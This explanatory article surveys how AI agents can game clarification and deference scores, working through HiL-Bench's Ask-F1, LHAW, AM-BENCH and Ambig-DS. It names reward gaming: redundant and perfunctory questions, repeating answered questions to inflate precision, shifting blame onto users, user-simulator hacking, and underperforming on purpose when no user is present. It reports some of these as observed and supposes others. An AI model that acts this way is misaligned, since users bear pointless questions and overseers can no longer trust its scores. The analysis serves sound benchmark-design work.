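# Gaming of clarification and deference scores by AI agents

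## What clarification scores are for and how they can be gamed

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, a calendar or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves things out. Suppose someone writes to an agent on Wednesday the 9th, "Book me a flight to London next Friday." Some English speakers would mean the 11th and others the 18th. The task is underspecified, meaning its instructions leave out, blur or contradict something the agent needs in order to do it correctly.

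The agent could pick a Friday and pay, or it could ask which of the two dates the user means. A clarifying question like this one asks the user for information the agent needs for the task. It is one form of deference, the wider practice of leaving a decision to the user. An agent also defers when it shows the user an itinerary and waits for approval, or when it hands the task back because every fare is over budget. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what agents can do, adds supplying passwords and settling conflicts between policies to the things agents hand back to people. It also warns that an agent that asks for confirmation of every action can cancel the benefit of delegating.

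Users often leave important information out of their requests. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues had a language model classify 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% lacked information that was hard to give a good answer without. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, mostly answered these requests directly anyway. The researchers attribute this to how companies trained chatbots. Raters judged single replies, so they never saw the next turn, where the benefit of asking a question would appear. A confident wrong answer can therefore look more helpful to a rater than a question.

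### Why developers began to score questions

Tests for agents also discouraged asking. Most supply complete instructions and check only the finished work. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lucky guess therefore earns the same mark as a checked answer. An agent that books the 11th without asking gets full marks if that date happens to be right. An agent that asks first can score no higher, and it scores lower if the test includes nobody to answer.

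This matters more in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts the same task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes the choices behind high-reward attempts more likely. Suppose the reward is 10 for the right Friday and 0 otherwise, and no user is present. Attempts that guess average 5 if both dates are equally likely, while attempts that stop to ask get 0, so training gradually removes the habit of asking. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a forum post from 2026, suggests that training environments with no user, or with a carelessly built one, have taught models on a large scale to press on whatever happens. The post is openly speculative, and its author admits having no direct evidence that the simulated users in such environments are sloppy.

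Developers responded by adding a user, normally simulated by a language model that holds the missing facts and plays the person who wrote the request. They also began scoring the agent's questions as well as its finished work, which separates failure to get the necessary facts from failure to use them. A completion score alone can't do this. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning problems in routing, staffing and similar fields. The models' first plans were unworkable on 5 to 28% of the tasks when they had every fact from the start, and on 58 to 98% when they had to ask a simulated user for some of the facts. The models could plan, but they mostly failed to find out what they needed to know.

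### What a question is worth

More questions are not automatically better, so a developer who wants to score them first has to say what a good one is worth. Decision theory has an old answer, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to agents:

value of a question = expected result with the answer − expected result without the answer − cost of asking

"Expected" means an average weighted by probability. For the result without the answer, the agent assigns a probability to each reading of the request and picks the action that would bring the most points on average. For the result with the answer, it revises those probabilities for each reply the user might give, picks the best action again, and averages the points over the replies. Each question also loses a fixed number of points, which stands for the user's time and attention. If the value of asking is above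 zero, the agent should ask; otherwise it should act.

In the London flight example, the agent gets 10 points for booking the right Friday and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 1 for asking. If both Fridays are equally likely, booking without asking scores 5 points on average. If the agent asks, it books the right Friday and gets 10, so the question is worth 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 points. But if the agent has read the user's calendar, found a meeting in London on the 18th, and is 95% sure of the date, booking without asking scores 9.5 on average, and the question is worth 10 − 9.5 − 1 = −0.5. With these scores, asking no longer raises the agent's expected score once it is at least 90% sure.

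The 90% threshold depends on the stakes. If the right date were worth 100 points, say, because the ticket is expensive and nonrefundable, an agent that is 95% sure would still gain 100 − 95 − 1 = 4 points by asking. Dong and colleagues varied the stakes too, giving 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. Across four kinds of task, agents that estimated the value of each question did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

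The value of a question also depends on what happens after a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the user's ability to correct the agent afterwards. Suppose the airline allows free changes, and correcting a wrong date is 2 points' worth of trouble for the user. An agent that guesses gets 10 points half the time and 8 the other half, or 9 on average. An agent that asks gets 10 − 1, also 9, so the question that was worth 4 is now worth nothing. In the paper's question-answering experiments, when corrections took little trouble, the agent often calculated that asking gained nothing over answering first and letting the user object.

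A missing fact can also be important without being worth a question. In one problem from Tang and colleagues, a planner must blend candy ingredients for the highest profit. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the planner doesn't need to ask about it. The true price of maltose does change the blend, so it is worth asking about. Tang and colleagues' measure doesn't use probabilities. For each hidden fact, software calculates how far each plan would fall short of the best one if the fact were true and if it were false. It then finds the plan whose larger shortfall is smallest and records that shortfall. A zero means that one plan is best either way.

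Anyone who scores single conversations can mistake a useful question for a worthless one. Suppose the agent would have guessed the 18th, asks, and hears that the 18th is right. The answer didn't change the booking, but the question was worth 4 when the agent asked it, because the other answer would have. A question is worthless only if every possible answer leads to the same booking. The formula then gives only the deduction for asking, which is −1 here.

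### How a score drifts from its aim

For most real tasks, nobody can compute this value, because it depends on what the user had in mind and what the agent would have done without the answer. Developers therefore score something they can count, such as whether the agent asked at all or how many of its questions addressed a gap that the developers planted in the task. These measures can track the value poorly even before anyone trains an agent on them. *CLEAT* (2026), which compares methods for teaching agents to ask, reports that methods with similar rates of asking on vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they tell vague instructions from complete ones.

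Training on a loose stand-in tends to loosen it further. Charles Goodhart, an economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes up in discussing how to give machines the right goals. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it a Goodhart effect when optimization destroys the relation between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. They distinguish four forms, which look like this for questions:

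- Regressional: every score contains some noise, so the agent with the highest question score partly owes it to luck, and its questions are probably less useful than the score suggests.
- Extremal: two questions may help where twenty do not, and training can carry an agent out of the range in which questions and results rose together.
- Causal: agents that notice gaps both ask more and do better work, so a reward for asking can produce the questions without the noticing.
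- Adversarial: an agent whose goal has become the score can act on the score itself, for instance by leaving the calendar unread so that a question about the date still counts.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) provides some direct support for the extremal form. In its experiments, models questioned a simulated user about incomplete bug reports before a coding agent started work. As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them. A well-known analogue of the causal form involves answer length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which long answers are good because they are informative. If a grader has learned to reward length, a model trained to score well with that grader will write longer answers that are no better.

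*Scaling Laws* uses "adversarial" for active manipulation, which its experimenters thought their models were too weak to attempt. Manheim and Garrabrant use the word more broadly. Their category includes the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The breeders didn't have to oppose the government's aim, because the bounty was enough of an incentive. A training reward can likewise lead a model to game a score without opposing its developers' aim.

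How much of this to expect depends on how the score is used. Manheim and Garrabrant link the size of the effect to how strongly the measure is optimized. A developer who only reports the score optimizes it weakly, perhaps by comparing ten models or by rewriting a prompt a few times and keeping the best version. Luck will inflate the best result, and that is probably the main distortion. When the score becomes a reward, training goes through thousands of attempts and reinforces whatever raised it.

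In the London booking example, suppose the reward is 10 for booking the right Friday plus a bonus of 1 for every question. If two agents both book correctly, one that asks only about the date gets 11, while one that also asks four idle questions gets 15. If we instead subtract 1 per question for the burden on the user, the first agent gets 9 and the second gets 5, so the bonus ranks them the wrong way round. This flaw might hardly show in a report on agents that never trained on the bonus, since nothing has pushed them to ask idle questions.

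*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the effect of such pressure in a related case. A model learned to write critiques of answers and was rewarded for matching what human critics had said. When the reward was recall, the share of the human points that the model covered, it wrote an excessive number of critiques. The experimenters then tried F1, which also penalises points no human had made. Late in a long training run, the model was repeating identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct outcomes fell. Although this model wrote critiques rather than questions, the same arithmetic applies, because Trinh and colleagues report an F1 score for questions and also derive a training reward from it.

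### Four ways of gaming

Gaming a score here means raising it without serving its aim. Agents also ask many bad questions when no score rewards asking. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which gave no points for asking, logged 609 questions from agents working in a web browser, and only 24% targeted a requirement that the user had left out. A claim of gaming therefore needs evidence that the score caused the bad questions.

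The easiest way to game a question score is to ask perfunctory questions, whose answers don't affect what the agent does next. For example, an agent might ask for a seat preference when the airline assigns all seats at the gate. Agents start out with little skill at avoiding such questions. Those that Tang and colleagues tested uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32 to 41% of the facts that didn't. Training can make this worse. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) lists superfluous clarifying questions among the tricks that models picked up while training against a small language model as judge. Those models were learning to imitate human conversation, not to carry out tasks, so the finding shows that a judge can reward empty questions, but not how often agents would learn to ask them. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a variant as a potential failure. An agent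 that earns reward whenever the user's reply shifts its next step could increase its reward by repeatedly asking "Could you tell me more?", because long replies shift that step a lot.

A redundant question is one that the user has already answered or that the agent could have answered from the information it has. Asking which city the user wants to fly to is redundant if the user has already named it, and so is asking for the date if it can be found in the user's calendar. *LHAW* (2026), a set of deliberately incomplete long tasks, has graders check for repeated questions and for questions about facts that the task states. Catching questions that the calendar answers would need a further check. Redundant questions can raise a score because the user can always answer them, and this kind of gaming has been documented. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that without a penalty for redundancy,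 their model turned stated facts into questions, such as asking what exit code a build returns when the report says that it fails with exit code 1. The model was rewarded for these questions even though the replies gave it no new information.

Responsibility shifting moves the agent's work, or the blame for its errors, to the user. An agent shifts work if it asks the user to compare the fares and send back a flight number. It shifts blame if it fills in the 11th without asking, lists the date among a dozen other details and requests approval. If the user approves, the wrong Friday is recorded as the user's decision. A score that counts requests for approval treats this the same as an honest check. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about escalation, which can be a graceful handover or a way to shift the burden. It asks that the agent make a concrete request, give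 its evidence and remain responsible after escalating.

It seems easy for an agent to shift blame onto its user. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions before they saw an assistant's recommendation. They spent less time reviewing it than the other half and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement they had in front of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who program with agents, concludes that leaving the final approval to the user does not establish meaningful human responsibility. These studies show that shifting blame would work on people, but neither trained an agent, so this form of gaming remains a possibility that has not been observed.

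User-simulator hacking happens when an agent learns behaviour that earns more reward from one simulated user without doing better for others. *LOGIGEN* (2026) named this problem and demonstrated it by training an agent on customer-service tasks twice, once with a simulated user whose replies varied little and once with one whose replies varied more. The agent earned higher reward, and earned it sooner, with the more predictable user. When a different language model played the user, the agent trained on predictable replies improved on retail tasks until about step 600 or 700 and then got sharply worse, though it still did well with the simulated user it had trained with. The experiment rewarded completed tasks, so the problem can arise even without a score for asking questions.

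Such a score would give the agent another thing to exploit, and simulated users are already often more forthcoming than people. In the London case, an agent might learn to open every booking with "Anything else I should know?" because the simulated user always replies with the exact date. A real user who thinks "next Friday" was clear would say no without giving the date.

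## Choosing a score for questions

The simplest clarification score records whether the agent asked anything. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses such a score. Its agents have a special action for requesting clarification, and an agent that uses it at least once in a run counts as having noticed that the task is underspecified, whatever it asked.

The easiest way to raise such a score is to ask one arbitrary question in every run, which gives 100% on a test made up only of underspecified tasks. The paper therefore also counts questions on fully specified tasks as errors and calculates an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (an average that stays close to the lower of the two). Precision is how often the task was underspecified when the agent asked a question, and recall is the share of underspecified tasks on which it asked. If half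 the tasks are underspecified, an agent that always asks has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. If nine in ten are underspecified, its F1 is 95%. Plain accuracy, the share of runs in which the agent chose correctly between asking and not asking, is harder to raise this way. With half the tasks underspecified, always asking gives 50%, the same as never asking.

*CLEAT* reports that its method asked on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly chose whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure, but its score on the second would equal the share of vague instructions in the test.

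### Full credit for any request

A yes-or-no record of asking can also feed into an estimate of task success. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has a fully specified version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that feed a model its context and manage its tool calls, for 20,160 runs in all. Nobody replied when an agent asked for something. To estimate what replies could have achieved, the researchers calculated:

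estimated success = observed result, if the agent requested nothing

estimated success = the same system's average on the fully specified task, if the agent made at least one request

Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of fully specified tasks and 20% of underspecified ones, and never asks questions. Its estimated success is 20%. If it began every run by asking about a minor detail, the estimate would rise to 70%, even though nobody answered and its work did not improve.

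This estimate would work very badly as a reward, but Huang and colleagues don't propose it as one. They wanted to compare how much different systems could gain from asking questions, and they avoided using a simulated user because how much information it gave would affect the comparison. They state that the estimate assumes the reply restores all the missing information and the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. The researchers applied the estimate only after the runs, so the agents had nothing to gain from it.

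The estimate's generosity makes one of the findings more convincing. When constraints were unclear or missing, the share of runs that finished the task fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. With the perfect replies that the estimate assumes, agents recovered much of the unfinished work in the other versions, but most of these constraint violations remained. A real user would rarely give a better reply, so answering the agents' existing requests would probably not have prevented most of the violations. The agents would have had to ask in more of the runs where a constraint was at stake.

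### Blocker recall

To score questions by their content, a developer has to know what information the task is missing. The usual method is to plant blockers, which are gaps that only the user's answer can fill, and to measure blocker recall, the share of a task's blockers that the agent's questions resolve. Unnecessary questions no longer raise the score, but they don't lower it, so the easiest way to raise recall is to ask about everything. If only the date was missing in the London booking, an agent that asks about the date, airport, airline, seat, luggage and meal still gets full recall.

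A coding benchmark briefly had the same flaw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes CodeProbe, a tool that scores agents on tasks drawn from Jarmak's own code repositories. Its scorer offered a reward based on recall, so an agent could have earned a perfect 1.0 by returning the entire repository, which would include every relevant item. Jarmak withdrew the reward after one day and made F1 the default, which also penalises irrelevant material. Recall remains available only if someone switches it on for a particular task. Jarmak doesn't report that any agent exploited the reward.

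Jarmak doesn't regard F1 as safe either, and mentions that agents might retrieve less or shape their text to suit the evaluator. Jarmak cites a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which suggests that no score will be safe. If two reward functions rank behaviour differently, and neither gives the same reward to everything, then across all possible behaviour some change raises one and lowers the other. The theorem covers a particular mathematical setting and doesn't show how hard such a change is to find. It can be much harder to find for some scores than for others, and a developer can work out the easiest way to raise each score.

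### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied the F1 remedy to questions. The benchmark has 300 tasks. In half of them the agent repairs real software, and in the other half it answers questions by querying a database in SQL. Human annotators took tasks that leading models could already do and placed three to five blockers in each, 1,131 in total. Some blockers are missing values, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing with no definition of "quick". Others are ambiguous, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that names southern ones.

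The annotators had to ensure that no answer could be guessed, found in the files, or revealed by another answer. The researchers then ran models on the tasks to check them. The success rate had to be at most 5% for models that had no way to ask, and close to 90% for at least one model given all the answers. Agents can find most of the gaps only after they start work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL task descriptions and the question tool but no access to the database, its blocker recall fell from 63% to 11%.

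A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers the agent's questions in place of a person. The model is frozen, meaning that it isn't updated, so each agent faces the same answerer. It compares the agent's question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the missing fact. Otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". A question can resolve only one blocker, even if it mentions several, and the answerer should reject questions that are too broad, such as "What else should I know?" Judged against human labels, 97% of the questions that the answerer accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones, so an agent will sometimes have to rephrase a good question.

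The score combines two measures:

question precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

blocker recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Elfeki and colleagues write that Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam". In their example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

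In the benchmark's first results, models performed much better when they were given full information than when they had to ask for it. Success in the table means at least one correct solution in three attempts (pass@3).

| Model and task type | Success, full information | Success, must ask | Question precision | Blocker recall | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, SQL | 87% | 5% | 25% | 15% | 19% | 1.0 |
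| GPT-5.4 Pro, SQL | 86% | 17% | 38% | 23% | 29% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 89% | 34% | 47% | 60% | 53% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 72% | 3% | 69% | 26% | 36% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, software | 64% | 2% | 61% | 31% | 38% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88% | 7% | 57% | 38% | 42% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 12% | 28% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

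On the SQL tasks, the four models rank in the same order by Ask-F1 and by success rate. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest success rate. One reason the rankings can differ is that an agent needs every blocker resolved to finish a task, while Ask-F1 gives partial credit. Suppose two agents work on tasks with four blockers each, and every question they ask resolves a blocker. One resolves all four on half its tasks and asks nothing on the rest, for an average Ask-F1 of 50%. The other resolves two blockers on every task, so it averages 67% but can't finish any task.

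Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order at the top is uncertain. The score column has no label, but its lowest entries fit pass@3 better than Ask-F1. GPT-5.3 Codex, for instance, is last with 4.33, and in the original paper it had a combined pass@3 of 4% and an Ask-F1 of 28%. Some older models score well above their published results (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33, against 24% in the paper), so part of the rise may come from changes in how the benchmark is run.

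If the column is indeed pass@3, the leaders now finish most of the tasks that they have to ask about. Pass@3 doesn't count or penalize the questions they needed, so an agent can raise its score by asking about every detail in turn. In *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), instructions that demanded questions raised the Codex agent's pass@3 from 7% to 53%. Ask-F1 is supposed to add the missing penalty for asking.

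### When one more question pays

How high that price is takes a little algebra. Let *b* be the number of blockers in a task, *n* the number of questions the agent has asked and *h* the number of hits, and suppose for now that each hit resolves a different blocker. Precision is then *h/n*, recall is *h/b*, and the formula simplifies to:

Ask-F1 = 2*h* ÷ (*n* + *b*)

For the 50-question example this gives 8 ÷ 55, or 14.5%, as it should. Now suppose the agent considers another question that has a probability *p* of hitting an unresolved blocker. Its expected score afterwards is 2(*h* + *p*) ÷ (*n* + 1 + *b*). This is higher than the present score if *p*(*n* + *b*) is greater than *h*, in other words if:

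*p* > *h* ÷ (*n* + *b*) = half the current Ask-F1

One more question therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of a hit is more than half the current Ask-F1. An agent that has asked four questions on a task with four blockers and hit one has an Ask-F1 of 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. It gains on average from any question with more than a one-in-eight chance of a hit. A hit would raise its score to 44%, while a miss would lower it by less than three points. Before an agent's first hit, its score is zero, so further questions can't lower it.

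The agent can work this out during the task. Each reply either contains a fact or reads "irrelevant question", so the agent knows its own hits and misses. It doesn't know the number of blockers, but every task has three, four or five. Across that range, the break-even probability for an agent with one hit in four questions is between 11% and 14%.

The break-even probability is half of Ask-F1, so it can't exceed one half. It is also always lower than the agent's precision so far, because it equals precision multiplied by recall ÷ (precision + recall), and that fraction is less than one. An agent with blockers left to find can therefore raise its score by asking more questions that are as likely to find a blocker as its average question so far. If its precision and recall are equal, questions half as likely to find one will break even. Claude Opus 4.6 had 62% for both measures on the SQL tasks,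 so its break-even probability was about 31%.

For the models in the table, this pressure was mostly helpful. Elfeki and colleagues worried chiefly about agents that ask too little, and GPT-5.3 Codex, which asked one question per SQL task, had plenty of room to ask more. But the pressure doesn't necessarily stop where further questions stop being worth the user's time. If filling a gap is worth 10 points to the user and answering a question takes away 1, a question is worth asking when its chance of filling a gap is above 10%. Ask-F1 sets the same threshold only when the agent's score is 20%. An agent with a higher score can protect it by skipping some questions the user would want, and an agent with a lower score can raise it by asking some the user would not want.

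The penalty for a useless question also shrinks as the agent asks more questions, so the score deters later ones far less. An agent that has resolved four of five blockers with four questions scores 89%, and a useless fifth question lowers that by 9 points. If it resolved the same four blockers with 50 questions, another useless question lowers the score by only a quarter of a point.

Ask-F1 can even give an agent that guesses persistently the same score as one that asks sparingly. On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks one question and finds a blocker has 100% precision, 25% recall and an Ask-F1 of 40%. An agent that asks 16 questions and finds all four blockers has 25% precision, 100% recall and the same Ask-F1. I would not call the second agent worse in every setting, since only the second can finish the task. But a user who had to answer twelve pointless questions might disagree,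 and Ask-F1 doesn't measure how much they minded.

### Repeated questions

The algebra above assumed that each hit resolves a different blocker, but the published formula counts a question as relevant if it targets any of the task's blockers, including one the agent has already resolved. Repeating a good question therefore raises precision without changing recall.

If the 50-question agent, which scored 14.5%, then repeats one of its four successful questions 50 times with slight changes of wording, 54 of its 100 questions are relevant. Its precision rises from 8% to 54% and its recall stays at 80%, so its Ask-F1 rises to about 64%, higher than any model in the table achieved. With more repeats, the score would approach 89%. An agent could thus search for blockers by brute force and then raise its precision by asking questions whose answers it already has.

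The researchers knew that repeats could be a problem, since the reward they designed for a training run deducts points for asking about a resolved blocker, but their paper's definition of Ask-F1 has no such deduction. The loophole is closed if the scoring code discards repeats before counting, and anyone who reimplements the score from the formula needs to add that step. The simplest way is to divide the number of blockers resolved, instead of the number of relevant questions, by the number of questions asked. The loophole has not shown up in the published results, where models averaged between 1.0 and 6.6 questions per task.

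Removing repeated questions would still leave perfunctory ones. An agent that asks about every blocker and then ignores the replies gets a perfect Ask-F1 and fails the task. In a milder example from Scale Labs, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both finished roughly 20% of the tasks, although Gemini's Ask-F1 was 43% and GLM's was 30%. Scale Labs attributes this to GLM making better use of the answers it got.

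### Gain in task success per question

A score can take the use of answers into account by measuring how much better the agent's work gets when it can ask. *LHAW* does this with 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools. A language model removed one or two pieces of information from each task. A simulated user knows the original instructions, answers questions about the removed pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else. Each model attempts the tasks with and without this user, which gives:

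gain per question = (success with the user − success without the user) ÷ questions asked

The number of questions is the total for the whole test. For example, in one set of 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 percentage points in partial progress, or 0.13 points per question.

Agents that ask too many questions score badly on this measure. On the online-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points in pass@3. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs, often more than once, and gained 0.07 points per question. Sonnet asked in 73% of its runs and gained 0.17 points per question. When two models benefit equally, it makes sense to prefer the one that bothers the user less.

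The easiest way to raise the ratio is to ask only the most valuable question. Suppose that in the London booking, asking about the date raises the expected result by 5 points, asking about luggage raises it by another 2, and each question puts a burden on the user equal to 1 point. Both questions are worth asking, and together they give a net benefit of 5 points. But the gain per question is 5 points if the agent asks only about the date and 3.5 if it asks about both, so the agent gets a higher ratio by not asking about luggage.

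LHAW's results contain a case like this. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had a gain per question of 0.24, the highest of any model on any of the three benchmarks. It asked in only 18% of its runs and gained 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.1 points on the same tasks, but its gain per question was 0.08.

An agent can also raise the ratio in ways that have little to do with asking well. The score appears to count messages to the user, so an agent can put five questions in one message and have them counted as one. Models already combine questions without any incentive to do so. When LHAW used a language model to look for faults in the questions, the most common was poor question quality, mainly because messages combined several questions. HiL-Bench avoids the problem by letting each question resolve only one blocker, though a busy person might well prefer one message with five questions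 to five interruptions.

An agent could also increase its gain by doing worse when no user is present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79% of the software tasks without help and did no better with it, so its gain per question was zero. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 69% without help and 91% with it. GPT-5.2 deserves credit for the higher final result, but a model that stopped trying to infer missing details would also do worse without help and appear to benefit more from its questions. No one has reported an agent learning to do this.

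The difference between the two conditions is also noisy. Gemini 3 Flash's partial progress on the software tasks was 7 points higher in the runs where it could ask questions, but it never asked any, so questions can't have caused the improvement. Dividing gains of a few points elsewhere by a small number of questions calls for similar caution.

The ratio's main omission is the burden a question places on the user, which LHAW leaves to future work. In one LHAW experiment, some prompts described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details, and others as a supervisor waiting to answer. The model asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points in partial progress with the executive, compared with 266 questions and 25.6 points with the supervisor. The gain per question fell from 0.13 to 0.09, so the ratio favours the behaviour that the executive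 prompt produced, even for a user who is waiting to answer.

The comparison changes when each question carries a penalty for the burden of answering it. Over 300 runs, the 142 extra questions averaged about one for every two tasks and raised progress by 8.9 points. They were worth asking if the burden of answering each one was less than about 19% of the value of a completed task. If a developer sets such a penalty and scores agents with the value formula, the point at which asking stops being worthwhile no longer depends on how many questions the agent has already asked.

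## Choosing test tasks, including some that need no question

Agents can learn different habits from the same scoring formula, depending on the set of tasks. If every task in the test is missing necessary information, an agent that always asks is never wrong about whether to ask. To catch this agent, the test needs control tasks, which are fully specified and need no question.

### Selectivity

The number of control tasks matters too. Let *q* be the share of tasks that have a gap, *A* the share of those on which the agent asks, and *C* the share of control tasks on which it asks. Then:

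share of correct decisions = *qA* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *C*)

If a share *q* of the tasks have gaps, an agent that always asks is right on *q* of them, and one that never asks is right on the other 1 − *q*. If an agent starts asking more often on all tasks, so that *A* and *C* both rise by 10 percentage points, its score changes by 10 × (2*q* − 1) points. It gains 8 points if 90% of the tasks have gaps and loses 6 if 20% do. Training on the first mix would push an agent to ask more about everything, and training on the second would push it to ask less, without it having to get better at telling which tasks have gaps.

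A simple measure that doesn't depend on the mix is selectivity:

selectivity = *A* − *C*

An agent that always asks scores 0 (100 − 100), as does one that never asks (0 − 0) or one that decides by coin toss (50 − 50). A perfect agent scores 100. A negative score means that the agent asks more often when nothing is missing than when something is.

Published rates can be hard to interpret if a paper doesn't report what share of its test tasks are vague. *CLEAT* reports two rates, which imply that its method asked questions on about 18% of clear instructions if half the test's instructions were vague, but on about 31% if 90% were vague. *When and What to Ask* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting separate rates for asking on vague tasks and for answering clear tasks directly.

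Selectivity counts a missed gap and a needless question as equally bad, though one will usually do more harm than the other. Like any yes-or-no record of asking, it also ignores what the agent asks, so a developer still needs a separate measure of the questions' content.

### Ordering agents to ask

HiL-Bench has no control tasks, because Elfeki and colleagues put blockers in every task. In HiL-Dynamics, Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench's tasks to study complete agent systems, including Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity and GLM-5.1 in OpenCode. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity come with a tool for asking the user questions, and the researchers added one to OpenCode. With default settings, the agents rarely asked questions. Some harnesses strongly discourage or block questions once an agent has moved from planning to writing code.

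The researchers then wrote detailed guidance on asking, repeated it in the agents' standing instructions and gave every agent a custom question tool. One version of the guidance let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the codebase, the program files it was working on. When the researchers replaced this with a rule that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough", Claude Code's pass@3 improved by 22%. (This must be a relative figure, since its best pass@3 in any version was 15%.) The change made no difference to Codex.

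Another version kept the strict rule and added that the agent "MUST ask" and would fail the task if it didn't. Codex went from 0.5 questions per pass to 4.7, and its pass@3 went from 7% to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per pass and reached a pass@3 of 12%.

Codex's gain is evidence that it could phrase useful questions when pushed, because finishing these tasks required asking about the right things.

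But the instruction also meant that Codex no longer had to judge whether a task had a gap. Every task in the set had one, so an agent that didn't ask would always fail, and Codex couldn't be penalised for asking unnecessarily. The strict rule was equally safe, because the annotators had made sure that the codebase never contained the answers. In an ordinary codebase, the same rule would require the agent to ask redundant questions. The published results don't include a run of this instruction on complete tasks. If Codex asked on all of those too, its selectivity would be zero.

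Trinh and colleagues don't interpret the gain as better judgement either. They conclude that agents ask well enough but still can't determine when they need to ask. They also conclude that guidance has to suit the harness, since wording that helps in one can do harm in another. They think Codex responds strongly to orders, while Claude Code is held back more by its tendency to infer answers itself.

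### Ask rates on clear tasks

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that HiL-Dynamics lacks. It takes 112 data-science tasks from two existing benchmarks and adds an unclear version of each. In 51 "target" tasks, the unclear version hides which column the agent should predict and adds a plausible second candidate. In the other 61 "metric" tasks, it leaves out the explanation of how predictions are scored. Before modelling, an agent can inspect the data and write either one question or "NONE". The open prompt just offers this choice. The strict prompt tells the agent to ask only if it cannot solve the task from the instructions and data, and warns of a penalty for unnecessary questions.

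The table gives ask rates on unclear tasks and on their complete originals, with the selectivity that follows from them.

| Model and task type | Open prompt, unclear / control | Selectivity | Strict prompt, unclear / control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, target | 98% / 88% | 10 | 96% / 2% | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, target | 100% / 98% | 2 | 51% / 8% | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, target | 100% / 100% | 0 | 67% / 2% | 65 |
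| Gemini 3.1 Pro, target | 98% / 51% | 47 | 94% / 0% | 94 |
| GPT-5.4, target | 94% / 65% | 29 | 33% / 4% | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, metric | 95% / 95% | 0 | 16% / 5% | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, metric | 79% / 87% | −8 | 0% / 5% | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, metric | 100% / 100% | 0 | 5% / 5% | 0 |
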